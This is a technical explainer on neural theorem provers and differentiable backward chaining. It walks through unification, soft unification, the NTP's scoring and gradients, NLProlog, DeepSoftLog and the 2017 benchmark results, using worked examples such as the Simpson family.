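# Learning logical rules by differentiable backward chaining, as an interpretable alternative to black-box sequence models

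## Logical rules, proofs and learning rules from examples

Differentiable backward chaining is a machine learning technique that combines logical proof with neural network training. To answer a query, such as whether one person is another's grandparent, a system works backwards through if-then rules until it reaches known facts. It learns the rules by adjusting numbers until proofs of true statements score high and proofs of false ones score low. Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017) introduced the main example, the neural theorem prover, in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*.

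The technique draws on two fields that long had little to do with each other. Stephen Muggleton founded the first, inductive logic programming (ILP), in 1991. ILP methods learn logical rules from examples, traditionally by searching through candidate rules. Neural networks, the second field, learn by making small numerical corrections and cope well with errors in their data, but they store what they learn in large arrays of numbers that are hard for people to interpret. A neural network that learned logical rules might tolerate errors and still produce something people can read.

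### A small knowledge base

An atom is a statement that a predicate holds of some things. In the atom father(Abe, Homer), the predicate is father, and Abe and Homer are constants, the names of particular things. An atom may also contain variables, here X, Y and Z, which can stand for anything. A rule has one atom as its head, the conclusion, and one or more atoms as its body, the conditions. A knowledge base is the collection of facts and rules that a prover may use. The following one is a shortened version of an example that Rocktäschel (2017), in *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing*, took from the Simpson family:

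1. father(Abe, Homer)
2. parent(Homer, Lisa)
3. parent(Homer, Bart)
4. grandfather(X, Y) ← father(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)
5. grandparent(X, Y) ← grandfather(X, Y)

The arrow means "if" and the comma between atoms means "and". Entry 4 therefore means that X is a grandfather of Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. Each variable is local to its rule, so the X in entry 4 is unrelated to the X in entry 5.

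No fact in the list links Abe to Bart, so a prover has to use the rules to answer the query grandparent(Abe, Bart). To apply a rule, it needs unification, which makes two atoms identical by filling in their variables. Unification compares the atoms position by position. A variable takes on whatever is in the same position in the other atom. Identical symbols match, and if two non-variable symbols differ, unification fails. The atoms grandparent(X, Y) and grandparent(Abe, Bart) unify with X = Abe and Y = Bart. The atoms parent(Homer, Lisa) and parent(Homer, Bart) do not unify, because Lisa and Bart are different symbols and neither is a variable.

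### Proving the query backwards and forwards

Backward chaining starts from the query. It looks for an entry whose head unifies with the query, then tries to prove each atom in that entry's body in the same way. A fact has no body, so a match with a fact proves that goal.

| Goals still to prove | Entry tried | Result of unification |
|---|---|---|
| grandparent(Abe, Bart) | 5 | X = Abe, Y = Bart |
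| grandfather(Abe, Bart) | 4 | X = Abe, Y = Bart |
| father(Abe, Z), parent(Z, Bart) | 1 | Z = Homer |
| parent(Homer, Bart) | 2 | fails: Lisa is not Bart |
| parent(Homer, Bart) | 3 | succeeds, nothing to fill in |
| none | | the query is proved |

Once Z is set to Homer in the third row, it has that value everywhere, so the remaining goal becomes parent(Homer, Bart). Rocktäschel and Riedel describe the procedure as two functions that call each other. OR tries every entry in the knowledge base and succeeds if any of them does, while AND goes through the atoms in a rule's body and succeeds only if all of them do. The table omits attempts that fail at the first symbol, such as matching the query against father(Abe, Homer).

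Forward chaining starts from the facts and checks the query only at the end. In the first round, father(X, Z) in entry 4 unifies with fact 1, which gives X = Abe and Z = Homer. The other condition, now parent(Homer, Y), unifies with fact 2 if Y = Lisa and with fact 3 if Y = Bart. This yields two new facts, grandfather(Abe, Lisa) and grandfather(Abe, Bart). In the second round, the body of entry 5 unifies with each of these and yields grandparent(Abe, Lisa) and grandparent(Abe, Bart). A third round adds no new facts, so the procedure stops. The derived facts include the query, grandparent(Abe, Bart), and also grandparent(Abe, Lisa), which was not needed to answer it.

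With rules of this simple kind forward chaining always stops. Four predicates and four people allow only 64 different atoms, and no round can go beyond them. Backward chaining has no such guarantee. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, use a small network of one-way links, from a to b, b to c and c back to a, with two rules:

- connected(X, Y) ← edge(X, Y)
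- connected(X, Y) ← edge(X, Z), connected(Z, Y)

Forward chaining derives all nine connected atoms and halts. A backward chainer checking whether a connects to an isolated point d would loop forever. Practical provers therefore limit proof depth or avoid cycles, and the neural theorem prover does both.

Both procedures also require names to match exactly. If fact 1 used the predicate dad instead of father, neither could prove the query, even though the connection is obvious to a human reader. Rocktäschel and Riedel use the pair grandfatherOf and grandpaOf to motivate soft unification, which scores how similar two symbols' vectors are.

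### Learning rules from examples

A proof derives conclusions from given rules, while ILP starts with some conclusions and looks for the rules. The standard definition of ILP uses entailment. A knowledge base entails an atom if the atom must be true whenever everything in the knowledge base is true. For rules like those above, this holds exactly when forward chaining eventually derives the atom.

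An ILP problem has three parts: background facts B, positive examples P, which are atoms that should follow, and negative examples N, which are atoms that should not. A solution is a set of rules R that meets two conditions:

- B together with R entails every atom in P.
- B together with R entails no atom in N.

Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, call a set of rules complete if it meets the first condition and consistent if it meets the second. In their illustration, Alice and Bob are Lego builders, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. Anything missing from these facts counts as false, so Bob does not enjoy Lego. The only positive example is happy(Alice), and the negative examples are happy(Bob), happy(Claire) and happy(Dave). If a rule body can use at most two of the three background predicates, there are six candidate rules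 for happy(X).

| Body of the rule | Who comes out happy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| lego_builder(X) | Alice, Bob | inconsistent |
| estate_agent(X) | Claire, Dave | incomplete and inconsistent |
| enjoys_lego(X) | Alice, Claire | inconsistent |
| lego_builder(X), estate_agent(X) | nobody | incomplete |
| lego_builder(X), enjoys_lego(X) | Alice | solution |
| estate_agent(X), enjoys_lego(X) | Claire | incomplete and inconsistent |

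Checking six candidates by hand is easy, but the number grows fast. A rule with the shape of entry 4 and a choice of 100 predicates for each atom in its body has 10,000 possible bodies, and a third atom raises that to a million. Some targets also need more than one rule. Evans and Grefenstette ask for a definition of even numbers, given only which number is zero and which number follows which. Their solution has three rules:

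- even(X) ← zero(X)
- even(X) ← even(Y), succ2(Y, X)
- succ2(X, Y) ← succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y)

The second rule is recursive, since even appears in both its head and its body. The predicate succ2, "two steps after", does not occur in the data, so the learner has to invent it. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) still defines the ILP problem this way and uses much the same example. In practice, most systems look for rules that entail as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible, because a single wrong label can make the strict problem unsolvable.

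### Embeddings, gradient descent and the trouble with yes or no

An embedding is a learned vector, a list of numbers, that stands for a predicate or a thing. A network might hold fifty numbers for father and another fifty for Abe, all of them random at the start. Training changes them by gradient descent. A loss function L measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, say 1 for a true atom and 0 for a false one. The gradient of L shows, for each number, how the loss would change if that number rose slightly. Every training step then shifts all the numbers a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

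θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the numbers together, ∇L for the gradient and η for the size of the step.

This only works if small changes in the numbers change the loss, and with a yes-or-no match they don't. Suppose a proof would succeed if dad matched father, and the vectors of the two predicates are 0.3 apart. A test for equality returns 0, and it still returns 0 if the vectors are moved to 0.29 apart. The loss stays the same, so the gradient is zero and the update leaves both vectors where they were, even though moving them closer would help. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) treats equality as an extreme measure of similarity that can only be 0 or 1, and describes the derivatives of such yes-or-no comparisons as "uninformative".

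Averaging the slope over many points does not help either. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger (2023) show this in *Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* with a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the average over sampled points is also zero. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2026) report the same problem with Boolean logic, sorting and looking up an item by its position in *SoftJAX & SoftTorch*. The usual remedy is to replace the jump with a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. An ordinary backward chainer makes a yes-or-no decision each time it compares symbols, so all of these comparisons need smooth replacements before gradient descent can train the chainer.

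### Sequence models as black boxes

The main alternative to a rule learner is a sequence model, a network that reads its input as an ordered list of items such as words. To give it the family query, a user would write out the facts one after another and put the question at the end. A recurrent network is a sequence model that reads the list one item at a time. *Bridging Deep Learning and Logic Programming for Explainability through ILP* (Dreossi, 2025) describes the network's hidden state, a vector that stores information about earlier inputs; at each step the network computes a new state from the current item and the previous state. An LSTM is a recurrent network with additional gates that control what the state keeps and drops. A transformer computes a new vector for each item as a weighted mixture of information from other items in the list, without keeping a running state of this kind.

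Either type can learn to answer grandparent questions, but neither stores anything like entry 4 as a separate piece that a person could look up. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated for anyone to comprehend from those that a company keeps secret. These models are black boxes in the first sense, because a person can inspect every weight of a published model and still not understand how it works. Evans and Grefenstette point out that this makes it hard to tell how far such a network has generalised beyond its training data. In weather forecasting, one of Dreossi's test cases, the lack of an explanation makes it harder for experts to check a prediction or improve the model.

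Rules differ from black-box models in readability only by degree. Evans and Grefenstette concede that learned programs also become harder to read when they are large and contain many invented predicates, though they still expect such programs to be easier to follow than a large array of numbers. A neural theorem prover is partly made of such numbers, since it represents predicates and constants as vectors.

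### Three questions about a readable rule

"Interpretable", applied to a system that produces rules, can mean that a person can read the rules, that the rules produce the predictions, or that reading the rules helps someone. People tend to use the word without distinguishing these claims.

Readability is the easiest property to check. Most people who know the notation can follow grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y) at a glance. But a rule that is readable and true may not explain a given prediction. Suppose a neural prover has learned this rule and also gives a high score to grandparent(Abe, Bart). If the vectors for Bart and Lisa are close together, the score could come entirely from a stored fact that Abe is Lisa's grandparent.

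Rudin describes the same gap in a case with higher stakes. A model that predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again might use age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both, a simple rule based on race could reproduce most of the model's predictions, but it would give a false account of how the model reached them.

Extracted rules are faithful if they give the same answers as the model they came from, which can be tested by running both on the same queries and counting the disagreements. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) also require a faithful explanation to reflect the model's actual reasoning. By their standard, a disagreement is enough to refute an explanation, but Rudin's example shows that matching answers don't prove it faithful. They think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable and would rather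 measure its degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can assess it only through indirect measures that rest on different assumptions.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other, which applies directly to rule learners. As an example, they cite attention weights, the mixing weights inside many language models, which some researchers accepted as explanations until later work cast doubt on them.

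Finding out whether a rule helps people requires experiments on people. Cropper and Dumančić cite a standard called ultra-strong machine learning, proposed by Donald Michie in 1988, which requires that people perform measurably better when given the learned rules. However, a system could meet this standard with explanations unrelated to how it works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresented how the system reached its answer.

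## How a neural theorem prover scores a proof

The neural theorem prover (NTP) runs backward chaining much as in the grandparent example, but replaces exact matching with soft unification. Each proof then gets a score between 0 and 1 instead of succeeding or failing. The score varies smoothly with the vectors, so gradient descent can train them.

### The three modules

Rocktäschel and Riedel build the network from three modules called unify, OR and AND, which pass a proof state from one to the next. A proof state contains the values assigned to variables so far, such as Z = Homer, and the proof's current score. At the start, no variable has a value and the score is 1.

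The unify module treats variables as ordinary unification does, and they leave the score alone. When it has to compare two predicates or two constants, it looks up their vectors and computes a similarity:

similarity(a, b) = exp(−‖θ_a − θ_b‖ / 2μ²)

Here θ_a and θ_b are the two vectors, the double bars are the straight-line distance between them, and μ controls how fast similarity falls with distance. Rocktäschel and Riedel set μ to 1/√2, so 2μ² equals 1 and the formula reduces to exp(−distance). Identical symbols have distance 0 and similarity 1. A distance of 0.7 gives a similarity of about 0.5, and a distance of 3 gives 0.05. If the vectors for dad and father move from 0.30 to 0.29 apart, their similarity rises from 0.741 to 0.748.

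After each comparison, the new score is the smaller of the old score and the similarity, so a finished proof scores as much as its weakest match. A partial proof that reaches unify with a score of 0.7 can't finish above 0.7. In *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing*, Rocktäschel explains that he uses the minimum because a proof succeeds only if all of its matches do. Multiplying the similarities would express the same idea, but he expected that to make training unstable on longer proofs, because the gradients could explode. With the minimum, a proof with one match at 0.82 scores the same as a proof with five matches at 0.82.

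OR and AND call each other as in ordinary backward chaining, but they pass proof states instead of success or failure. OR passes AND one state for each entry whose head it has unified with the goal. AND then calls OR on each atom in the entry's body, continuing from each state that OR returns. The output is a list of proof states, one for each way of proving the goal.

A depth limit d keeps the recursion finite. AND lowers the limit by 1 whenever it calls OR, and a branch fails when the limit reaches 0. Rocktäschel and Riedel used d = 2 in their experiments, so a proof could apply one rule and then had to end in facts. The earlier proof of grandparent(Abe, Bart) applied two rules in succession, so it would need d = 3.

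The NTP also does not apply the same rule twice within a proof. It detects repeated use by checking whether a variable already has a value, which Rocktäschel and Riedel call a simple heuristic. This check prevents endless loops but also blocks useful recursion. For example, proving that 4 is even from the recursive definition given earlier requires using the same rule twice.

### What training can change

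Training changes only the vectors. Each predicate and constant has one, and in rules that the NTP has to learn, vectors also take the place of the unknown predicates.

Everything else stays symbolic, so a variable takes a single constant as its value, not a blend of several. The knowledge base and the shape of the query determine which proofs exist. Rocktäschel and Riedel construct the network once, before training, and use it for every query of the same shape, such as those with one predicate and two constants. Training changes the scores of proofs but can't add or remove proofs.

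The score of a query is the highest score among its proofs:

score(query) = max over proofs of (min over matches of exp(−distance))

The prover scores each proof by its worst match, the one with the largest distance, and picks the proof for which this distance is smallest.

### A worked example

Take a knowledge base with two facts and one rule:

1. fatherOf(Abe, Homer)
2. parentOf(Homer, Bart)
3. grandfatherOf(X, Y) ← fatherOf(X, Z), parentOf(Z, Y)

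The query is grandpaOf(Abe, Bart). Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, would fail immediately, because no entry has the predicate grandpaOf. Suppose that in the NTP the vectors for grandpaOf and grandfatherOf are 0.2 apart. The proof then runs as follows:

- OR unifies the query with the head of entry 3. The predicates have a similarity of exp(−0.2) = 0.82, so the score falls from 1 to 0.82. X becomes Abe and Y becomes Bart.
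- AND passes on the first condition, now fatherOf(Abe, Z). It matches fact 1 exactly, with Z = Homer, and the score stays at 0.82.
- The second condition is now parentOf(Homer, Bart), which matches fact 2 exactly. The finished proof scores 0.82.

OR also unifies the query directly with fact 1, which compares grandpaOf with fatherOf and Bart with Homer. If the distances for these two pairs are 0.9 and 1.1, the similarities are 0.41 and 0.33, and this alternative proof scores 0.33.

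There are four more proofs. To score them, suppose also that grandpaOf is 1.0 from parentOf, fatherOf is 0.5 from parentOf, and Abe is 1.3 from Homer and 1.4 from Bart.

| Proof | Worst match | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, then fact 1, then fact 2 | grandpaOf and grandfatherOf, 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Query directly to fact 1 | Bart and Homer, 1.1 | 0.33 |
| Query directly to fact 2 | Abe and Homer, 1.3 | 0.27 |
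| Rule, then fact 1 for both conditions | Abe and Homer, 1.3 | 0.27 |
| Rule, then fact 2 for both conditions | Abe and Homer, 1.3 | 0.27 |
| Rule, then fact 2, then fact 1 | Abe and Bart, 1.4 | 0.25 |

The query's score is 0.82, the maximum over its proofs. Some of the other proofs are absurd, but the NTP still scores them. The last one uses "Homer is a parent of Bart" as evidence that Abe is the father of Bart, and then "Abe is the father of Homer" as evidence that Bart is his own parent.

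### Which vectors the gradient moves

For a query labelled true in the training data, the loss is −log(score). The score is exp(−0.2), so the loss is 0.2, the distance between the vectors for grandpaOf and grandfatherOf. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving these two vectors towards each other. With a step size of 0.01, each vector moves by 0.01, the distance shrinks to 0.18 and the score rises to 0.835.

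No other vector moves, because the maximum discards the other five proofs and the minimum discards every match in the winning proof except the worst. If the query is labeled false, the loss is −log(1 − score) and the gradient pushes the same two vectors apart. At this distance, the gradient is about 4.5 times as strong as it would be for a true label, so a single wrong label can undo several correct ones.

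The outcome depends heavily on where the vectors start. If grandpaOf and grandfatherOf begin 1.5 apart, the proof through the rule scores only 0.22, and the direct match to fact 1 wins with 0.33. The gradient then pulls Bart towards Homer, because they are the worst match in the winning proof. Once those two are less than 0.9 apart, the gradient starts pulling grandpaOf towards fatherOf. The query's score improves at every step, yet the vector for grandfatherOf, the head of the rule, never moves. Rocktäschel and Riedel acknowledge that NTPs can take a long time to place similar symbols close together and to use rules effectively.

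### Why almost no branch fails

In Prolog, most attempts to match a goal fail on the first symbol, so the prover abandons them after almost no computation. In the NTP, any two predicates match to some degree, and so do any two constants. Apart from the depth limit, a branch fails only if two atoms have different numbers of arguments or if it would apply the same rule twice. With the three-entry knowledge base above, the only failures are the three attempts to use the rule inside itself.

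The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Rocktäschel and Riedel consider a knowledge base of 1,000 facts and one rule with two conditions. The first condition matches all 1,000 facts, and for each match the second condition also matches all 1,000, so a single rule produces a million proof scores. A third condition would raise this to a billion. Only one of the million proofs receives a gradient. One of several ways to cut the number of proofs is to keep only the best few matches for the first condition, as Rocktäschel and Riedel do.

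Prolog reports failure when it can't prove a query, but the NTP gives every query of the right shape a score above zero, so a user has to choose a threshold or compare the scores of several candidate answers.

Older systems for approximate matching set a minimum similarity, so a match could still fail. *Higher-Order Pattern Unification Modulo Similarity Relations* (2025) continues this non-neural tradition, using a fixed table of similarities and a cut value. Its matching algorithm returns a result only if the degree of similarity is at least the cut value, and a theorem guarantees that the reported degree is correct. For a prover that learns, however, a cut value brings back the original difficulty, because two symbols whose similarity is below the cut are never matched in a proof, and so no gradient can bring them closer.

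### Matching sentences instead of symbols

Soft unification is most useful where exact matches are rare, as in ordinary text. *NLProlog* (Weber, Minervini and colleagues, 2019) uses it to answer questions that require combining several documents. The system finds the names in each sentence and turns every pair into a fact, with the rest of the sentence as the predicate. The sentence "Socrates was born in Athens and his father was Sophronicus" produces three facts, one for each pair.

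A pretrained sentence encoder turns these long predicates into vectors, and a small trainable network adjusts them. NLProlog measures similarity by the angle between two vectors:

similarity(a, b) = (1 + cos(angle)) / 2

Vectors that point the same way have similarity 1, vectors at right angles have 0.5, and opposite vectors have 0. The system takes either the minimum or the product of the similarities within a proof and, like the NTP, takes the maximum across proofs. It ignores pairs whose similarity is 0.5 or less. Once it finds a proof with a higher score, it raises the threshold to that score. This doesn't change the final score, because a partial proof's score cannot rise as the proof grows.

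NLProlog did well on the development data. On MedHop, a set of questions about drug interactions, it answered 65.8% correctly, against 52.6% for the better of two neural question-answering systems. On four sets of questions from WikiHop, which draws on Wikipedia, it beat both systems on three and tied on the fourth, which had only 29 questions. But on the hidden MedHop test set it scored only 29.3%, 18.5 percentage points behind one of the systems it had beaten in development. Weber and colleagues could not diagnose the cause.

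Weber and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without any rules, accuracy on MedHop fell only from 65.8% to 64.3%. Without the network that adjusts the vectors of names, it fell to 37.1%. On WikiHop, too, removing the rules lowered accuracy less than removing this network. They concluded that the system did much of its reasoning by moving names close together. In one proof, it inferred that a concert hall was in Russia by treating the hall as if it were Saint Petersburg, the same kind of shortcut as matching Bart to Homer in the worked example.

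The shortcut also caused many of the mistakes. Weber and colleagues examined 55 WikiHop questions that NLProlog got wrong and at least one of the neural systems got right. In 49% of them, NLProlog had matched the wrong names. For example, it would choose a record label because the label came from the same country as the artist.

Other systems use soft matching without learning rules from examples. *Conversational Neuro-Symbolic Commonsense Reasoning* (Arabshahi, Lee and colleagues, 2020) presents a prover that looks for unstated assumptions in everyday commands. Given a request for an early alarm if it snows, the prover must infer that only heavy snow matters, because only heavy snow slows traffic. Soft matching lets it handle different wordings, and it prompts the user for knowledge it lacks. In a user study, it found a chain of reasoning for up to 45% of the tasks.

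*On LLM-generated Logic Programs and their Inference Execution Methods* (Tarau, 2025) applies soft matching only to facts and involves no training. Its system, Softlog, uses an existing encoder to store sentences as vectors and accepts those nearest to a query within a set distance. In one demonstration the cut-off is 0.70, and a question about not knowing where you are going retrieves quotations at distances of 0.587 and 0.672. Softlog records each accepted match as an ordinary rule. Adding these rules to the program produces a conventional logic program that returns the same answers, so a reader can inspect every approximate step.

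### Properties that soft unification should have

Maene and De Raedt (2023), in *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic*, proposed four properties that soft unification should have. By their analysis, the NTP has only one of them, while their own system, DeepSoftLog, has all four.

| Property | What it requires | NTP | DeepSoftLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-defined | Logically equivalent programs give a query the same score | no | yes |
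| Non-redundant | A detour through an extra symbol never raises the score of a proof | no | yes |
| Connected | A symbol can lie between two others, more similar to each than they are to one another | yes | yes |
| Effectively optimizable | Every proof of a query can receive a gradient | no | yes |

Maene and De Raedt use colours to explain connectedness. White and grey might have a similarity of 0.5, grey and black also 0.5, and white and black only 0.25. The same numbers can illustrate their argument that the NTP is not well-defined, which compares two small programs:

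- The first contains the rule eq(X, X) ← p(X) and the facts p(white), p(grey) and p(black).
- The second contains the same three p facts and, instead of the rule, the facts eq(white, white), eq(grey, grey) and eq(black, black).

The two programs entail exactly the same atoms, but they give the query eq(white, black) different scores. In the first program, the only way to prove the query is to match white with black, which scores 0.25. In the second, the query can also match eq(grey, grey), by matching white with grey and black with grey. Each of these matches scores 0.5 and the proof takes their minimum, so the query's score doubles to 0.5 because the same knowledge is written in a different form.

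Better vectors can't solve this as long as the prover takes the minimum. For the detour through grey to score no higher than the direct match, white and black would need a similarity of at least 0.5, and then grey would no longer lie between them. Maene and De Raedt prove that non-redundancy and connectedness can never both hold when the prover uses the minimum.

Multiplying the similarities removes the conflict. The detour through grey then scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, no more than the direct match. With exp(−distance), a detour never outscores a direct match, because multiplying two similarities is equivalent to adding their distances, and a route through a third point is never shorter than the straight line. The NTP's similarity formula is therefore suitable, and the problem is how the prover combines the similarities.

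DeepSoftLog treats each similarity as the probability that two symbols match. The score of a proof is the product of its probabilities, and the score of a query is the probability that at least one proof holds. Several proofs may rely on the same match, so the system can't just add their scores. It first rewrites the set of proofs as a formula that counts shared matches correctly.

For the two best proofs of grandpaOf(Abe, Bart), the method gives 0.82 for the proof through the rule and 0.41 × 0.33 = 0.14 for the direct match to fact 1. The proofs share no soft match, so the query scores 1 − (1 − 0.82) × (1 − 0.14), which is about 0.84. The gradient now reaches all three pairs of vectors. It is about 0.84 for the distance between grandpaOf and grandfatherOf, and about 0.03 for each of the two distances in the direct match. The proof through the rule would also have received some of the gradient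 if it had started with the lower score.

Rocktäschel had rejected multiplication for fear of exploding gradients. Maene and De Raedt worried about the opposite problem, gradients that shrink almost to nothing over many steps. They give every vector length 1 and use the angle between vectors as the distance. This limits how large the distance can be, and they set the maximum at a right angle. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so at the start of training almost all symbols are about as dissimilar as they can be.

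One test of these properties uses a task in which a system infers the region of a country from the regions of its neighbours. DeepSoftLog averaged 97.7 out of 100. Its average fell to 23.7 with the minimum in place of probabilities, and to 28.3 with a similarity function that violates non-redundancy. These drops probably exaggerate how much the properties matter. The original NTP also uses the minimum and averaged 87.4 on the same task, so the minimum alone does not explain a score of 23.7. It may fit badly with the rest of DeepSoftLog's design.

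Probabilities also take a lot of computation. Calculating them exactly is one of a class of counting problems with no known efficient general method, so large programs require approximations. A common approximation keeps only the best few proofs, but Maene and De Raedt acknowledge that this can bring back the NTP's tendency to get stuck on a bad proof. DeepSoftLog also reduces computation by having the programmer mark which terms have vectors. All other symbols must match exactly, so many branches fail early, as in Prolog.

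### Work since 2025

Researchers are still working on the NTP's training problems. In *Improving Soft Unification with Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods* (2025), Cui, Chionh and colleagues attribute these problems to sparse gradients and a complex objective. They combine NTPs with knowledge graph embeddings, which score single facts directly from vectors and are easier to optimise but harder to interpret. They report that the combination substantially improves accuracy and computational efficiency. Rocktäschel and Riedel had already trained an NTP jointly with a model of this kind to address the same problems.

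*Embeddings as Probabilistic Equivalence* raises the more basic objection that soft unification has undesirable side effects in both learning and inference. To fix this, it proposes equivalence semantics, a new definition of what a probabilistic logic program means. DeepSoftLog had kept the existing definition and expressed soft matches within it.

Another approach keeps unification exact and uses vectors only to guide the proof. In *DeepProofLog* (2025), a goal and the head of a rule must unify in the ordinary sense, and a network learns to score the possible steps from vectors that represent the goals. *High Quality Embeddings for Horn Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes vectors for whole atoms instead of single symbols. Training moves atoms close together if they unify and far apart if they don't, and a backward chainer can use the distances to decide what to try first. In systems like these,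 a poor vector may misdirect the search, but it can't make the symbol for a concert hall unify with the symbol for a city. The drawback is that grandpaOf and grandfatherOf are once again unrelated symbols unless someone supplies a rule that connects them.

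## How the prover learns rules, and why it often misses them

In the worked example, the grandfather rule was already in the knowledge base. A neural theorem prover can also start with rules whose predicates are blank and fill them in during training. The 2017 experiments suggested that this worked on small datasets. In a 2019 test on data with known rules, the prover almost always missed rules with more than one condition, even when it predicted facts fairly well.

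### Rule templates

A rule template fixes the shape of a rule and leaves its predicates open. The template for the grandfather rule is:

p(X, Y) ← q(X, Z), r(Z, Y)

Here p, q and r are unknown predicates. Each has its own vector, which starts at random values and doesn't belong to any predicate in the data. The pattern of variables never changes, so this template can only produce rules that go from X to Y through some Z.

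Rocktäschel and Riedel let the user choose the templates and the number of copies of each. On three of their four datasets, the prover had 20 copies of the template above, 20 of p(X, Y) ← q(X, Y) and 20 of p(X, Y) ← q(Y, X). A template can also use one unknown predicate twice, as in p(X, Y) ← q(X, Z), q(Z, Y). This suits a relation like locatedIn, where a place inside a region is also inside whatever contains that region.

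The prover uses an unfinished rule like any other. Suppose it has to prove grandfatherOf(Abe, Bart) from fatherOf(Abe, Homer) and parentOf(Homer, Bart). At the start, the rule's vectors p, q and r are 1.2 from grandfatherOf, 0.8 from fatherOf and 0.9 from parentOf, respectively. The worst match sets the score, so the proof scores exp(−1.2) = 0.30. If no other proof scores higher, the gradient pulls p and grandfatherOf together. Once they are less than 0.9 apart, r and parentOf become the worst match, and the gradient starts to move them instead. Over many examples, the three vectors can settle close to three real predicates.

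### True facts, corrupted facts and hidden facts

Training needs false atoms as well as true ones, but most knowledge bases list only true facts. Rocktäschel and Riedel therefore corrupt each known fact by replacing its first constant, its second constant or both with random ones. From parentOf(Homer, Bart) they might get parentOf(Lisa, Bart), parentOf(Homer, Abe) and parentOf(Bart, Lisa). They exclude known facts and draw new corruptions at every training step. Each batch contained 10 known facts and 40 corrupted ones.

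A corrupted atom can be true by accident. If the knowledge base lacks the true fact parentOf(Marge, Bart), corruption may produce this atom, and training will treat it as false.

The loss adds up the two terms from the previous section over the whole batch:

L = − Σ log(score) over known facts − Σ log(1 − score) over corrupted facts

This is the negative log-likelihood, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions.

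When training on a known fact, the prover sets the score of that fact's match with itself to 0, so it has to find a proof from the remaining facts and rules. Otherwise, every known fact would match itself perfectly, with a score of 1, a loss of 0 and a gradient of 0, and the prover would learn nothing from true facts.

Early in training the vectors are still random, so the proof scores are mostly noise, and only the best proof of each fact receives a gradient. To speed things up, Rocktäschel and Riedel trained the prover together with ComplEx, a link-prediction model that scores a single fact directly from its vectors. The entries of these vectors are complex numbers, with a real and an imaginary part. For a predicate s and constants i and j, the score is:

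ComplEx(s, i, j) = σ( Σ Re(s_k · i_k · j̄_k) )

The sum runs over the vector positions k, Re takes the real part, the bar flips the sign of the imaginary part, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Because of the bar, swapping i and j can change the score, so ComplEx can represent one-way relations such as parentOf.

The combined system, NTPλ, uses the same vectors for the prover and ComplEx, and minimises the sum of their losses. ComplEx only helps to shape the vectors during training, after which the prover answers queries alone.

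### Decoding and confidence

A trained rule is still a set of vectors, which rarely match those of known predicates exactly. Decoding replaces each vector with the nearest known predicate. If vector p ends up 0.05 from grandfatherOf, q 0.10 from fatherOf and r 0.35 from parentOf, the decoded rule is grandfatherOf(X, Y) ← fatherOf(X, Z), parentOf(Z, Y), which doesn't show these distances.

Rocktäschel and Riedel report a confidence for each decoded rule, equal to the lowest similarity between any of its vectors and the predicate that replaced that vector. In this example the similarities are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, so the confidence is 0.70.

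The confidence is an upper bound on the score of any proof that uses the rule. Such a proof has to match r with a known predicate, and the closest is parentOf, so it can't score above 0.70. Poorly matched constants can lower the score further. The confidence does not measure how often the rule is true, so even a false rule would have a confidence of 1 if its vectors were identical to those of known predicates.

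### The results of 2017

Rocktäschel and Riedel compared the plain NTP, NTPλ and ComplEx, then one of the best link-prediction models, on four small knowledge bases. The Countries data contain 244 countries, 23 subregions and 5 regions, with only two predicates, locatedIn and neighborOf. The task is to predict the regions of 20 test countries, and it comes in three versions:

- S1 removes the regions of the test countries but keeps their subregions, so the prover can go from country to subregion to region.
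- S2 also removes their subregions, so the prover has to use the region of a neighbouring country.
- S3 also removes the regions of training countries that border a test or development country, so the prover has to go through a neighbour's neighbour.

The metric was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 when every true answer ranks above every false one. Over ten runs, the plain NTP averaged 90.8 on S1, 87.4 on S2 and 56.7 on S3, while ComplEx averaged 99.4, 88.0 and 48.4. The NTP's results also varied much more between runs (±15.4 on S1, compared with ±0.4 for ComplEx). NTPλ scored significantly higher than ComplEx on all three versions.

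The other datasets cover kinship terms (Kinship), political relations between countries (Nations) and medical concepts (UMLS). The models ranked each true test fact among all its corrupted versions. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the true fact's position, so it is 1 if the true fact always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Dataset | ComplEx | NTP | NTPλ |
|---|---|---|---|
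| Kinship | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Nations | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| UMLS | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Rocktäschel and Riedel concluded that their model, NTPλ, beat ComplEx on three of the four knowledge bases. The difference was slight on Nations, where NTPλ ranked the true fact in the top three more often (89% against 84%) but had a slightly lower mean reciprocal rank.

They also published some of the rules that NTPλ had learned on Countries, including these two:

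- locatedIn(X, Y) ← locatedIn(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y), with confidence 0.90
- locatedIn(X, Y) ← neighborOf(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y), with confidence 0.63

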